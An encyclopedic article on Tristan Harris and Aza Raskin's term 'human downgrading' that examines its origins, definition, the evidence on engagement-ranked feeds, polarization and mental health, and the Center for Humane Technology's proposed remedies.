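# Human downgrading: the Center for Humane Technology's account of the harms of engagement-optimized technology

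## What "human downgrading" means and where the term came from

Human downgrading is Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin's term for the damage they say technology companies do to human minds and societies by competing for attention. They introduced it in April 2019. Harris, a former "design ethicist" at Google, and Raskin, a fellow technologist, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology (the Center), a US nonprofit that campaigns over the incentives behind digital products. The term covers addiction, isolation, teenage depression, outrage, misinformation and polarization. Many people had complained about each of these before 2019, but Harris and Raskin claimed that they form a single system driven by the competition for attention.

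### Engagement and the attention economy

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by watch time, clicks, likes, replies, and return visits. Engagement optimization means choosing content or design features by how much engagement the company expects them to produce.

In outline, a social media company logs what each person did with earlier posts and trains a statistical model on the logs. When the person opens the app, the model estimates how likely they are to click on, reply to or keep watching each available item. Software puts the items with the highest estimates at the top and logs what the person does next. Suppose the company wants to maximize watch time. A person has a 90 percent chance of watching a calm lecture for three minutes and a 40 percent chance of watching a conspiracy video for ten, and otherwise skips either one at once. The expected watch times are 2.7 and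 4 minutes, so the software ranks the conspiracy video first, even if nobody at the company likes conspiracy videos.

Companies can filter design features the same way, by showing a new feature to some users and keeping it if those users stay longer. Infinite scroll, where new posts load without end, takes away the natural place to stop. Harris told the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2019 that pulling down to refresh a page works like a slot machine, because people keep pulling even when nothing new is there.

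Advertising makes all this profitable. Axios' *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* reports that Google, Facebook and Twitter make more money the longer people stay engaged. Newport wrote in *Facebook's Fatal Flaw* that Facebook began as a place to look at friends' profiles when bored, then switched to an endless feed that algorithms fill, and profited hugely because people spent much more time there each day.

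The attention economy is the market in which companies compete for people's limited attention, usually to sell it to advertisers. The supply barely grows. Harris told the podcaster Kent Bye that it takes nine months to make a new human being and plug them in (Bye, in *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris*), so a company that wants more attention mostly has to take it from a rival, or from sleep, work and friends. Harris calls the result a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", in which each company appeals to a more basic human impulse than its competitors did. He says the race began with slot-machine rewards, moved on to follower counts and likes, which made people crave attention from one another, and then became a contest over whose algorithm predicts people best. He told Axios that a company that drops out alone "will just get killed by the guys who don't have those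 ethics".

Engagement measures what people do, and Harris disputes the assumption, which companies often make, that it also measures what people want. Everybody on a highway looks at a car crash, he told Bye, but nobody would conclude that drivers want crashes. He distinguishes what works on a person from what that person would choose on reflection, and much of the case for "downgrading" depends on that distinction.

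### From Time Well Spent to a new phrase

Harris did magic tricks as a child, studied at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab and joined Google when it bought his company in 2011. In 2013 he made a slide deck at Google titled "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention". According to Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning*, he argued in it that small design choices such as push notifications become massive distractions at scale. The deck went viral inside Google, but by Harris's account nothing changed. According to his biography at the Institute for New Economic Thinking, he left in 2016 to work full time on Time Well Spent, a campaign that asked companies to respect users' time. In 2018 he, Raskin and Randima Fernando founded the Center, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *About Us*.

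By then the campaign seemed to be succeeding. Mark Zuckerberg adopted "time well spent" as a goal for Facebook. Apple and Google introduced tools that let people track and limit their phone use, and Facebook and Instagram added notices about time spent and a way to snooze the apps. The Center for Humane Technology's *Tristan Harris* profile credits the movement with having "sparked product changes" at Facebook, Apple and Google, and Harris said these features reached more than a billion phones.

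It is hard to tell how much of that credit the campaign deserves, because most of the claims come from Harris and the Center. *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)* offers some outside support. It presents the wellbeing dashboard in Android 9, released in 2018, as the culmination of five years of thinking that began with Harris's slides. Opinions differ on whether the tools helped people. The headline of Molla's *Tech companies tried to help us spend less time on our phones* continues "It didn't work", while David Greenfield, the founder of the Center for Internet and Technology Addiction, told Futurism that they were "better than nothing".

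Harris himself didn't claim much more for the features, which he called "the tiniest baby steps" in his launch talk (Harris, in *Humane*). But he drew a lesson about vocabulary from the episode. People at technology companies had started to hear phrases like "attention economy" and "hijacking our minds" in one meeting after another, and he argued that pressure on a company consists entirely of this repetition. So he wanted a phrase for the bigger complaint, telling the audience, "We've been missing a name for this problem."

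The phrase "time well spent" was inadequate because it directs attention to how long people use a product. Companies could answer that complaint with a chart of minutes spent, and several did. By the summer of 2019, Harris was rejecting the old framing. "This isn't about addiction, it's not about time," he said in an Associated Press interview published in Sentinel Colorado.

The launch was held in April 2019 at a jazz hall in San Francisco, before a hand-picked audience of about 300. Axios reported that many were academics, nonprofit leaders and long-standing critics of the industry, and that a few people came from Apple, Google and Twitter. *Technology Ethics Campaigners Offer Plan to Fight 'Human Downgrading'*, a Reuters story carried by Voice of America, reported that Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak attended, as did Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor who had turned against the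 company. Harris told the audience that futurists had spent years watching for machines to overtake human strengths, and had missed the earlier point when machines overtook human weaknesses. He added that a magician needs only the weaknesses. If the trend continued, he said, it "could be the end of human agency".

### The definition and its three claims

The Center for Humane Technology's own written version is *Technology is Downgrading Humanity*, a short manifesto for the launch. The copy in circulation links to a newspaper article of June 3, 2019, so somebody revised it after the event. *Technology is Downgrading Humanity* describes addiction, social isolation, outrage, misinformation and political polarization as "all part of one interconnected system", which it names human downgrading, and calls the race for attention the underlying cause. On June 25 Harris gave the Senate Commerce Committee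 a fuller list, writing that while the industry upgraded its machines, it was "downgrading attention spans, civility, mental health, children, productivity, critical thinking, relationships, and democracy".

The list is an odd mix. An attention span belongs to a person, civility to dealings between people, and democracy to a country, and "children" isn't a capacity at all. The list also changes. Harris added free will in the launch talk, and mass narcissism and "election engineering" in the Associated Press interview. Because the list is so loose, the term's meaning has to come from what Harris and Raskin claim about the items. They make three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

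Harris and Raskin first claim that human capacities are declining. The word "downgrade" implies an earlier, better level, but they never give a date or a measure for it. Harris admitted to Bye that attention span and polarization are hard to measure, and complained that the platforms hold much of the relevant data. A decline would not by itself show that technology is to blame, since teenage depression, for example, could be rising for reasons unrelated to phones.

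They also assert that the declines share one cause, but they describe that cause inconsistently. In the launch document, it is the race for attention, driven by the advertising business model. In his Senate testimony, Harris named it as "an increasing asymmetry between the power of technology and the limits of human nature". He connects the two by arguing that the race gives companies a reason to build up that power and use it. But a government or a subscription service might also know how to exploit people's weaknesses without selling advertisements, so what the term covers depends on which cause one chooses.

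The Center also asserts that the harms feed one another. Harris (2019), in *How to reverse human downgrading*, an abstract for a conference talk, calls them "one connected system of mutually reinforcing harms". He told the senators that shorter attention spans favor shorter messages about complicated problems. These messages please people who already agree and enrage the rest, and the anger leads to pile-ons, uncharitable readings and less trust. He also said that isolation makes people more open to conspiracy theories. Showing that the harms share a cause would not be enough to establish that they reinforce one another. If they do, repairing one harm alone won't last, and the Center's launch document warns of an endless game of "whack-a-mole".

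### How it differs from similar terms

Screen addiction affects a person who can't stop using a device. Smartphone addiction has no single definition, Futurism noted, and surveys often just ask people to rate themselves on a scale. Addiction is one of the harms Harris lists, but "human downgrading" also covers harm to people who aren't addicted or don't have an account. He told the senators that someone who never opens Facebook still lives among voters who act on what it recommends, and still sends children to school with the children of parents who picked up anti-vaccine theories there.

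Human downgrading is about what an activity does to a person or the people around them, and the hours spent are at most a clue to that. The older Time Well Spent complaint was about wasted time, meaning how much time people spend and whether they regret it. A person can waste an evening on solitaire without harming their judgment or friendships.

Human downgrading is harder to compare with "surveillance capitalism", the business scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term for how companies record what people do and turn the records into profitable predictions. When Bye called surveillance capitalism the elephant in the room, Harris turned the discussion to the unequal power between platforms and users. He had said earlier in the conversation that big platforms' hold on data doesn't explain why attention spans shrink or why people believe conspiracy theories, and that the trouble "has nothing to do with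 the tech or the data or the privacy".

That last remark can't be quite right, even by Harris's own account. His predictive model of each user, which he calls a voodoo doll, consists of clicks, likes and viewing history, and he told Bye in the same interview that the business model rewards companies for gathering more data and building a better doll. So Harris and Zuboff are describing much the same system, but they object to different things about it. Zuboff's term fits a firm that quietly sells its customers' location records. Harris's doesn't, because the sales may leave the customers' attention and friendships unchanged. Harris would worry about an app that ranks posts by raw reply counts, because it can push the angriest post to the top even if it keeps no user profiles and involves hardly any surveillance.

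### Where the definition applies and where it runs out

Someone who spends two hours a day on a language course and is glad of it on reflection is not being downgraded. No capacity on Harris's list has declined, and the use passes his test of what a person wants on reflection. This is true even if the course uses streaks, the running counts of consecutive days that Harris names among the industry's tricks, so a manipulative feature is not enough on its own to count as downgrading. The case is less clear if the learner values the course but is also drifting away from friends because of it. The test of reflection and the list of capacities then lead to opposite conclusions, and Harris and Raskin give no rule for choosing between them.

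A person who spends five minutes a day in a feed and comes away despising their political opponents is a clear case of human downgrading if the company ranks the feed by predicted engagement and the ranking produced the contempt. Civility and democracy are both on the list of harms. This kind of case is probably the best argument for having the new term, because a screen-time chart would show nothing wrong. Both conditions matter, because if the same contempt came from a feed of friends' posts in date order, the race for attention would not obviously be to blame. A single user's case also can't show that harms reinforce each other across a society. Calling the contempt a loss is itself a judgment. Users who think their opponents deserve it would say the feed had made them better judges, and the definition contains no neutral baseline for settling the disagreement.

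The hardest case is a state propaganda campaign that would exist even without engagement ranking. Going by the launch document, the term covers any extra reach that ranking gives the campaign, but not the campaign itself. However much the campaign damages a country's shared sense of what is true, the race for attention didn't cause it. Harris told the senators that when the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election came out, coverage by the Russian state broadcaster Russia Today was the most recommended among more than 1,000 monitored channels. Russia would have made those broadcasts anyway, so only the recommending counts as downgrading. The definition gives no way to divide the resulting harm between the broadcaster and the platform.

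The testimony's broader wording leads to a different conclusion. If the cause is technology's growing power over human weakness, then a government that targets frightened people with fake videos is doing what Harris describes, whether or not a platform ranks anything. Some of the Center's own examples depend on ranking and others don't. The launch document lists "election manipulation" among the harms, along with the 2017 violence in Myanmar. It says false stories made that violence worse while Facebook had four Burmese speakers to monitor 7.3 million users. The complaint about too few moderators would stand even if Facebook had shown every post in the order it arrived.

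## The argument that one cause drives the harms, and the evidence for it

Harris and Raskin's claim that all these harms are one problem depends on four premises. First, companies that sell advertising earn more when they hold more attention, so they compete for it. Second, software tuned for engagement holds the most attention by exploiting human weaknesses. Third, this exploitation damages mental health, shared truth and democracy. Fourth, each kind of damage makes the others worse, so fixing them one at a time fails. A reader can accept that Facebook sells attention and still doubt that its feed has made people hate each other.

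### The race for attention

Advertising gives a platform a reason to want more of people's time, and ranking by engagement does get it. Twitter ran internal tests in which people spent longer on the site when it ranked their feed by predicted engagement than when it showed the newest posts first, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, got a similar result without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they assigned 4,965 American users of X, the renamed Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on an index of engagement than those who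 stayed. (A standard deviation measures how widely people ordinarily differ, and researchers usually call an effect below 0.2 small.)

The race for attention is older than social media. Harris told the Senate Commerce Committee that the children's television host Fred Rogers had testified there 50 years earlier about a race to the bottom in television. Broadcasters also sold attention, but they had to show everyone the same program. If things have become worse since then, the most likely reason is that software now chooses what each viewer sees.

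The main objection is that companies may be worse at competing for attention than Harris assumes. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 adults a browser extension that either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds alone or altered them with one of five algorithms. Some of the algorithms favored constructive posts, and one added reliable news. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. On average, the altered feeds cut people's time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, as one would expect if those companies had already tuned their feeds for time. On X, people spent 0.32 minutes *more*. That's only 19 seconds a day, and only on desktop computers, but outsiders couldn't have increased the time at all if X's feed had already maximized it. Companies do have an incentive to capture people's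 time, but it doesn't force them to use one particular feed, and a company can sometimes make its feed less hostile without reducing the time people spend on it.

### Ranking and human weakness

A feed's ranking rule, somewhat simplified, is a weighted sum of predicted actions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a prediction about what this user will do with this post, such as the chance of a reply or the expected minutes of viewing. Each w is a weight the company chooses based on how much it values the action. Milli and colleagues report that in April 2023 Twitter's rule used predictions for ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

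Suppose a platform can offer someone two videos, a guide to fixing bicycle brakes and a clip of two politicians shouting at each other. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Weight | Brake guide | Shouting match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected minutes watched | 1 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Chance of a like | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a reply | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| **Score** | | **2.3** | **4.1** |
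| Viewers who say afterwards that they want more like it | 0 | 80% | 35% |

The shouting match scores much higher than the brake guide, although far fewer of its viewers are glad they saw it. Viewers' approval has no weight in the ranking, and real platforms rarely ask for it. If the company asked and could predict the answers, giving approval any weight above 4 would put the brake guide first.

The example also helps explain Harris's claim that technology overwhelms human weaknesses before it surpasses human strengths. The model in the example works without any understanding of politics or anger, using only a record of what kept similar people watching. It can therefore overcome someone's self-control while being much less intelligent than they are. Harris compared pressing play on YouTube to playing chess against Garry Kasparov. He added that companies can gain control by predicting people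 better or by making people simpler and easier to predict, and said they were doing both.

Harris's favorite evidence was YouTube's promotion of conspiracy theories, but his numbers for it are shaky. He told the senators that YouTube had recommended videos by Alex Jones, the conspiracy broadcaster, 15 billion times, "more than the combined traffic" of four large news organizations. The launch document's source for the 15 billion is a tweet by Guillaume Chaslot, whom Harris describes as a whistle-blower on YouTube's recommendations. Viewers may ignore a recommendation, so comparing recommendations with other sites' traffic makes little sense. The figure for flat-earth videos is "hundreds of millions" of recommendations in Harris's testimony but "millions" in the launch document attached to it. In his launch talk, Harris acknowledged that YouTube had already reduced its recommendations of flat-earth,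 anorexia and anti-vaccine videos.

Later studies of YouTube viewing give another reason for doubt. They found that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were looking for that material, as Milli and colleagues note. Gauthier and colleagues likewise report that studies of YouTube and Google search found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only views like their own. Annie Chen and her coauthors published one of the YouTube studies in 2023, well after the company's changes, so it can't settle how much the recommendations mattered in 2018.

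Harris was on firmer ground with the claim that each moral-emotional word in a tweet raises its retweet rate by 17 percent. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, put the effect at 20 percent in the original study, 15 percent in a large replication and 12 percent across the available research. So 17 percent was a fair number in 2019 and is a bit high now. (Harris told the senators that it applied to words of "moral outrage", which is a narrower category.)

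A correlation of this kind can still mislead. As a deliberately absurd test, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, counted the X's, Y's and Z's in messages. The letters predicted more sharing in four of their six datasets, according to a passage that Bownds (2022) quotes in a blog post of the same title. Moral language may also predict sharing less strongly than references to political opponents do. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that each word referring to the opposing political side raised the odds of sharing by about 67 percent, against 10 percent for a moral-emotional word. These figures describe what users choose to share. They suggest what a ranking model would learn from users but don't measure what the ranking then does.

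They also leave open whether people share such things out of weakness or because they like them. In *'Lately, my algorithm is trash'* (Mineo, 2026), Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein says he likes recommendation algorithms and finds personalization "often highly beneficial", but objects when an algorithm exploits people's ignorance or biases. Telling the two apart requires asking users what they want and comparing their answers with what the feed gives them.

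In February 2023, Milli and colleagues showed 806 Twitter users a shuffled mix of the top ten tweets from their engagement-ranked feeds and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed, and asked about each tweet. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political sides (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the engagement-ranked ones very slightly higher overall (0.06), but they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets lower (0.18).

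This is good evidence for Harris on politics, because Twitter's ranking showed people angry political material they said they didn't want. But people mildly preferred the rest of what the algorithm chose, so it's poor evidence for a general hijacking.

The same researchers then built a feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a real platform might do better. Still, Harris wants technology both to respect people's considered wishes and to rebuild common ground, and on this evidence a feed that granted those wishes might leave people with less common ground.

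### Mental health, truth and democracy

Harris told the senators that "high depressive symptoms" among girls aged 13 to 18 rose 170 percent between 2010 and 2017, after nearly two decades of decline. He gave no source. In his launch talk two months earlier, he had credited the psychologist Jean Twenge and described a graph that showed 17 percent in 1991 and 20 or 21 percent in 2013. That is an increase over years when, according to his testimony, the rate was falling. The 170 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the graph. A 170 percent rise from 20 percent would put 54 percent of girls in the high-symptom group. Perhaps Harris meant that the rate rose *to* 170 percent of its old level, which would be 34 percent.

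The rise may be real and serious whichever number is right. But a graph of depression rising as social media spread can't establish Harris's claim that the research shows "pretty deterministically" what social validation does to young girls. Emily Weinstein, who studies teenagers and technology at Harvard, told Mineo about a 16-year-old whose feed was full of posts urging marriage at 18 and children by 20. Such a feed could plausibly distort a girl's idea of a normal life, but one girl's account doesn't show how often this happens or whether it makes anyone ill.

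Two of the randomized experiments that altered adults' feeds also measured well-being. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect after seven weeks, and Stray and colleagues found none after six months. Neither result is much evidence for or against Harris's claim, which was about girls, and about likes, follower counts and beauty filters. The experiments changed which posts adults saw but left likes and follower counts in place.

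On shared truth, Harris said that fake news spreads six times faster than real news. The figure comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which traced about 126,000 stories tweeted by some 3 million people between 2006 and 2017. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and false stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, as The Outline reported. Harris's figure is therefore accurate for the time taken to reach 1,500 people. The sample includes only stories that fact-checkers had investigated, so it leaves out most ordinary news.

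A bigger problem with using the figure against engagement ranking is that Twitter introduced its feed algorithm in 2016, after most of the period the researchers studied. Vosoughi himself told The Outline that he didn't think Twitter and similar platforms were the cause. People have always liked passing on rumors, he said, and "it's just that it's now amplified".

Researchers usually measure the harm to democracy by affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. The early experiments did not support Harris's account. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. In other trials, they hid reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources. None of these changes affected polarization, although the chronological feed changed the political content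 people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms.

Gauthier and colleagues give a reason not to conclude too much from that. On X, people who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favorably. Switching away from it didn't change these views. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An experiment that turns an algorithm off can therefore miss its earlier effects. But neither switch affected affective polarization, so the study supports the claim that a feed can change people's opinions, but not the claim that it makes them dislike each other more.

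Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of hostile posts directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, an experiment that *Science* published in 2025. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and had a language model check political posts for eight kinds of partisan or antidemocratic hostility. The software moved posts with at least four kinds down the feed for some participants and showed others more of them. After a week, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale than a control group did, while those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change lasts.

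This experiment shows that hostile posts can make people more hostile, but not that the race for attention puts those posts in their feeds. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, though political posts in general got more than other posts. Perhaps a ranking rule spreads hostility mostly by spreading political posts. The evidence on whether hostility keeps people on the site is mixed. The 2024 text reports no significant effect on time spent, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X.

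Stray and colleagues' longer experiment narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees and raised their general trust in other people by 1.7 points out of 100. In fairness to Harris, these are probably underestimates, because the extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and everyone who writes the posts still had the old incentives. If a platform changed its feed for everybody, politicians and journalists might start writing differently.

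American affective polarization has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the growth began long before Facebook had a feed. Stray and colleagues also found no change in support for partisan violence, and they acknowledge that some scholars see little connection between disliking the other party and rejecting democratic norms. The Center's launch document calls human downgrading an "existential threat to humanity". The experiments support the much more modest claim that ranking can make people a little angrier at each other and that better ranking can partly undo this.

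### Whether the harms feed one another

Harris told the senators that short attention leads to simple messages, then to outrage, pile-ons and finally distrust. The evidence is weakest for the first steps. In his launch talk, Harris said that people focus on a computer screen for an average of 40 seconds. A single average can't show a decline, and this one covers computer use in general, so it doesn't show that feeds are responsible either. His example of a simple message was the 140-character tweet, but Twitter set that limit itself and doubled it in 2017, so the limit is poor evidence that users' attention was shrinking.

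*Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* examines the step from outrage to pile-ons, using tweets by politicians, journalists and activists. In all three groups, tweets with more moral language had more hate speech in their replies. This is a correlation, because the study observed existing tweets and did not vary their wording. A tweet's length and complexity made very little difference, which is some evidence against Harris's idea that brevity causes the anger. But all tweets are short, so the comparison would miss a difference between a tweet and an essay.

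Experiments support the step from outrage to distrust. Carriere, in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, summarizes studies from 2023 in which people who viewed an outrage-filled feed judged their whole network to be angrier and became more polarized. The rise in trust that Stray and colleagues measured is also consistent with this step.

The chain is a loop only if the distrust also feeds back into its start. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which less polarized users went on to like and share less polarizing content. That suggests a smaller loop, in which a hostile feed makes people hostile, they share hostile posts, and the ranking model learns to show more of them. This smaller loop doesn't include attention spans or loneliness.

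None of these researchers tested the whole loop, and their methods couldn't have. They changed the feeds of scattered individuals whose friends kept their usual feeds, so they couldn't detect any effect that travels from person to person and back. A proper test would have to change the feeds of entire communities and track attention, tone and trust for long enough to see which changed first.

The remaining, practical claim is that treating the harms one at a time fails. Stray and colleagues' results don't fit this claim very well. Polarization fell and trust rose, but well-being, empathy for opponents and knowledge of the news did not change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. If the harms were tightly linked, some of the improvement should have spread to the other measures. But the drop in polarization was tiny, at 0.027 standard deviations, so any effect on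 those measures may have been too small to detect.

YouTube's changes to its flat-earth, anorexia and anti-vaccine recommendations are also a problem for the claim, because the company apparently did treat those harms one at a time. Harris replied that YouTube had fixed only the cases that English-speaking journalists had found, and that nobody was looking for the equivalents in languages its engineers don't speak. He compared moderators to people catching boulders on a hillside while the platform keeps tilting the hill. That's a good argument for changing the ranking rule instead of chasing individual videos, but it would be just as good if the harms had no effect on one another.

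## The proposed remedy, its reception and its critics

When Harris and Raskin launched the term, they also presented a plan to reverse what it describes. At the launch, Harris mocked the small fixes then on offer, saying that turning a phone's screen gray or switching off notifications was like answering climate change by banning straws. He also thought that ethics courses for engineers and payments to users for their data would fall well short, and he refused to wait for more research. He wanted to change how products arrange people's social lives, whose interests AI serves, and what companies get paid for.

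### The three-part agenda

"Humane social systems" are products designed around how people think and get along. Harris's example was loneliness. Someone who feels alone and opens a messaging app has to work out which of a thousand contacts to write to, and people who feel low are bad at remembering who once offered to help. He proposed a screen that shows them the friends who have offered to help. For political arguments, he wanted small groups with a facilitator and well-chosen questions. He praised Change My View, a forum that began on Reddit and rewards people for changing someone else's mind. After the launch talk, he told Reuters that Facebook could prompt a user who shows signs of depression to call a friend who had been supportive.

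The Facebook idea is attractive, but the company would have to detect depression and know which friends had helped last time. That takes the same intimate model of a person that Harris calls a voodoo doll. Bye raised a similar worry when he interviewed Harris, saying he didn't want software to register how people feel, even if it could. Harris proposed making the models work for the user rather than destroying them, and he called this "humane AI".

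Harris proposed placing platforms under a fiduciary duty, which requires someone such as a lawyer to put a client's interests ahead of their own. In *Optimizing for Engagement*, his written testimony to the Senate, Harris (2019) argued that lawyers and therapists owe this duty because they know more than their clients and hear their secrets. He said platforms have an even bigger advantage in both respects, yet treat users as equals who have freely signed a contract. He compared Facebook to a priest who hears two billion people's confessions and earns his living by selling access to the confession booth. Since nobody would accept that from a priest, a platform with a fiduciary duty couldn't do it either. Harris told Bye that the duty "kills the business model". In its launch document, the Center for Humane Technology called for prohibiting advertising models that exploit this kind of relationship.

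The analogy explains what is wrong with the priest better than it explains what a platform should do. A lawyer can ask a client what they want, but a platform would owe the duty to billions of people whose interests conflict, and serving each of them loyally might not serve the public. When Milli and her colleagues built feeds from the tweets people said they wanted, the feeds were less angry but also showed people less from the other political side.

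Harris admitted he hadn't solved this. He told Bye that Zuboff's answer is that companies shouldn't make money from predictions about people at all. He sympathized but thought countries without such scruples would outcompete those with them. He also didn't want to lose useful predictions, such as spotting pancreatic cancer early from someone's searches.

The last part of the agenda, "regenerative incentives", would reward companies for helping people. Harris wanted dating apps, for example, to compete to find people relationships instead of keeping them swiping. In KQED's *former techies find new work as technology detox activists*, he suggested that paid subscriptions might encourage social media companies to compete for something other than attention. He told the senators that Netflix probably has fewer "dark patterns", meaning interface tricks that steer people into choices they didn't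 intend, because its customers pay. But Weird Things' *tristan harris wants to save you from technology with inane technobabble*, a hostile blog post about the launch, makes the fair point that Netflix has no incentive to get people to stop watching either.

Harris made his most specific proposal in written answers to senators, published in the official hearing record, *Optimizing for Engagement* (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, 2024). Energy companies used to earn more when customers used more power, until regulators broke that link through a policy called decoupling. Harris imagined the same for platforms. A company would keep its profits from a low level of basic use, and any profits beyond that would fund research on humane technology and a wider range of media.

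Suppose, for illustration, that a platform earns one cent for every five minutes a person watches, and the regulator sets the limit at 30 minutes a day. Someone who watches for 90 minutes brings in 18 cents, but the company keeps only six, so it gains nothing from the extra hour. It still gains by stretching ten minutes into thirty, and it earns the same whether the person watches a bicycle repair guide or two politicians shouting at each other. The rule might reduce compulsive use, but it would do little for someone who learns to despise their opponents in five minutes a day. The proposal is odd because Harris was telling interviewers that the problem wasn't time. He also suggested that companies stop tying employees' bonuses to engagement, which would at least remove a manager's personal reason to favor divisive content.

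### A shared name and a thousand people

Harris thought the agenda needed a name because, as he wrote in his conference abstract, how people define problems dictates how they look for solutions. Without a shared name, the Center argued, one group works on addiction and another on fake news, and neither sees the common cause. With a shared name, employees could bring up human downgrading at work "three times a day", and voters could tell politicians they didn't want their kids downgraded. Politicians would then change the companies' incentives, shareholders would start making demands, and investors would fund alternatives.

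Harris's evidence was the phrase "Time Well Spent". He had lobbied Google, academics and celebrities for about three years without result. Then the phrase caught on, and Apple, Google and Facebook all shipped new features. But during the same period, a wider backlash against technology companies surged after the 2016 US election, so the phrase may have contributed less to these changes than Harris thought.

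Facebook also showed how easily a company can take over a friendly slogan, as Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel describe in "Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself", a May 2018 essay for the Guardian. When Mark Zuckerberg adopted "time well spent", he said Facebook's changes had cut total use by about 50 million hours a day, or 5 percent, in favor of "meaningful" contact between friends. Tarnoff and Weigel replied that Facebook learns the most from this kind of contact. The company uses it to calculate how close any two users are, and the resulting score improves both the feed and ad targeting. Facebook's results for the next quarter beat Wall Street's estimates by nearly $600 million.

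"Human downgrading" is harder for companies to use in their marketing than "time well spent", because it describes a harm rather than a benefit they can promise.

Harris compared human downgrading to climate change, but he was more hopeful about it because he thought only about 1,000 people would need to change what they do. He told Bye that he meant a couple of hundred managers, designers and executives at about five companies, perhaps a dozen key regulators and policymakers, and a couple of hundred people building decentralized alternatives.

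The figure of a thousand people is a guess, and it is less encouraging than it sounds. Harris had been one of those people, and in three years as Google's design ethicist he changed nothing. Roger McNamee, who advised the Center, told Axios that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon would find it "really hard" to respond fully because their business model was part of the problem. If each of the thousand would lose by changing alone, something has to make them change together. Harris's best candidate was the law, and he told Axios that change would come far faster if Google and Facebook had to pay for the harm their products do.

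### How far the term spread

Journalists quickly picked up the phrase "human downgrading". Versions of it appeared in Axios and Reuters headlines in April 2019 and in The Star's *Ex-Googler Harris on how tech ‘downgrades’ humans* (2019) that August. All three put it in quotation marks, treating it as Harris's expression rather than an established term.

Harris's argument found support at the Senate hearing on June 25. John Thune, the Republican chairman, said he had called the hearing partly to prepare a bill that would let people use platforms without algorithms driven by their personal data. Brian Schatz, the senior Democrat, complained that companies were "letting algorithms run wild". Neither senator used the term "human downgrading" in his opening remarks, and neither did Harris, although it was in his written testimony.

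Another term, "persuasive technology", got the attention. Maggie Stanphill, a director at Google, said that the company, including YouTube, did not use it. Schatz asked her to clarify, and after her answer he said, "I don't know what any of that meant." Broadband Breakfast headlined its article on the hearing *Senate Hearing Created a Clash With Google Over the Definition of ‘Persuasive’* (2019).

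By February 2020, the Center for Humane Technology (2020) was using the term in its stated mission, "to reverse human downgrading by realigning technology with our humanity".

Later that year Netflix released *The Social Dilemma*, Jeff Orlowski's documentary, with Harris as its central figure. Between interviews with former technology employees, the film tells a fictional story about a teenager. In a scene that dramatizes Harris's voodoo doll analogy, three men, all played by the same actor, prod a digital double of the boy to keep him scrolling. The film brought Harris's argument to far more people than the 300 at the launch, but it did so under its own title, so its popularity isn't evidence that the phrase "human downgrading" caught on.

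Courts and governments have since taken up part of the complaint. *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More than Social Media* (Asharq Al-Awsat, September 2026) reported that social media companies were paying huge sums and facing thousands of lawsuits over claims that they had harmed young users, and that governments around the world were working to curb minors' access to the platforms. The article doesn't attribute the lawsuits or the government action to the Center's term, and families could have sued without having heard it.

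The lawsuits resemble what Harris asked for in 2019, because damages make harmful design expensive. Limits on minors' access are further from his agenda, since they change who may see a feed but not how the company ranks it or earns money from it. Both deal with harm to children separately from polarization and misinformation, the piecemeal approach that the Center said would fail.

### Existing scholarship

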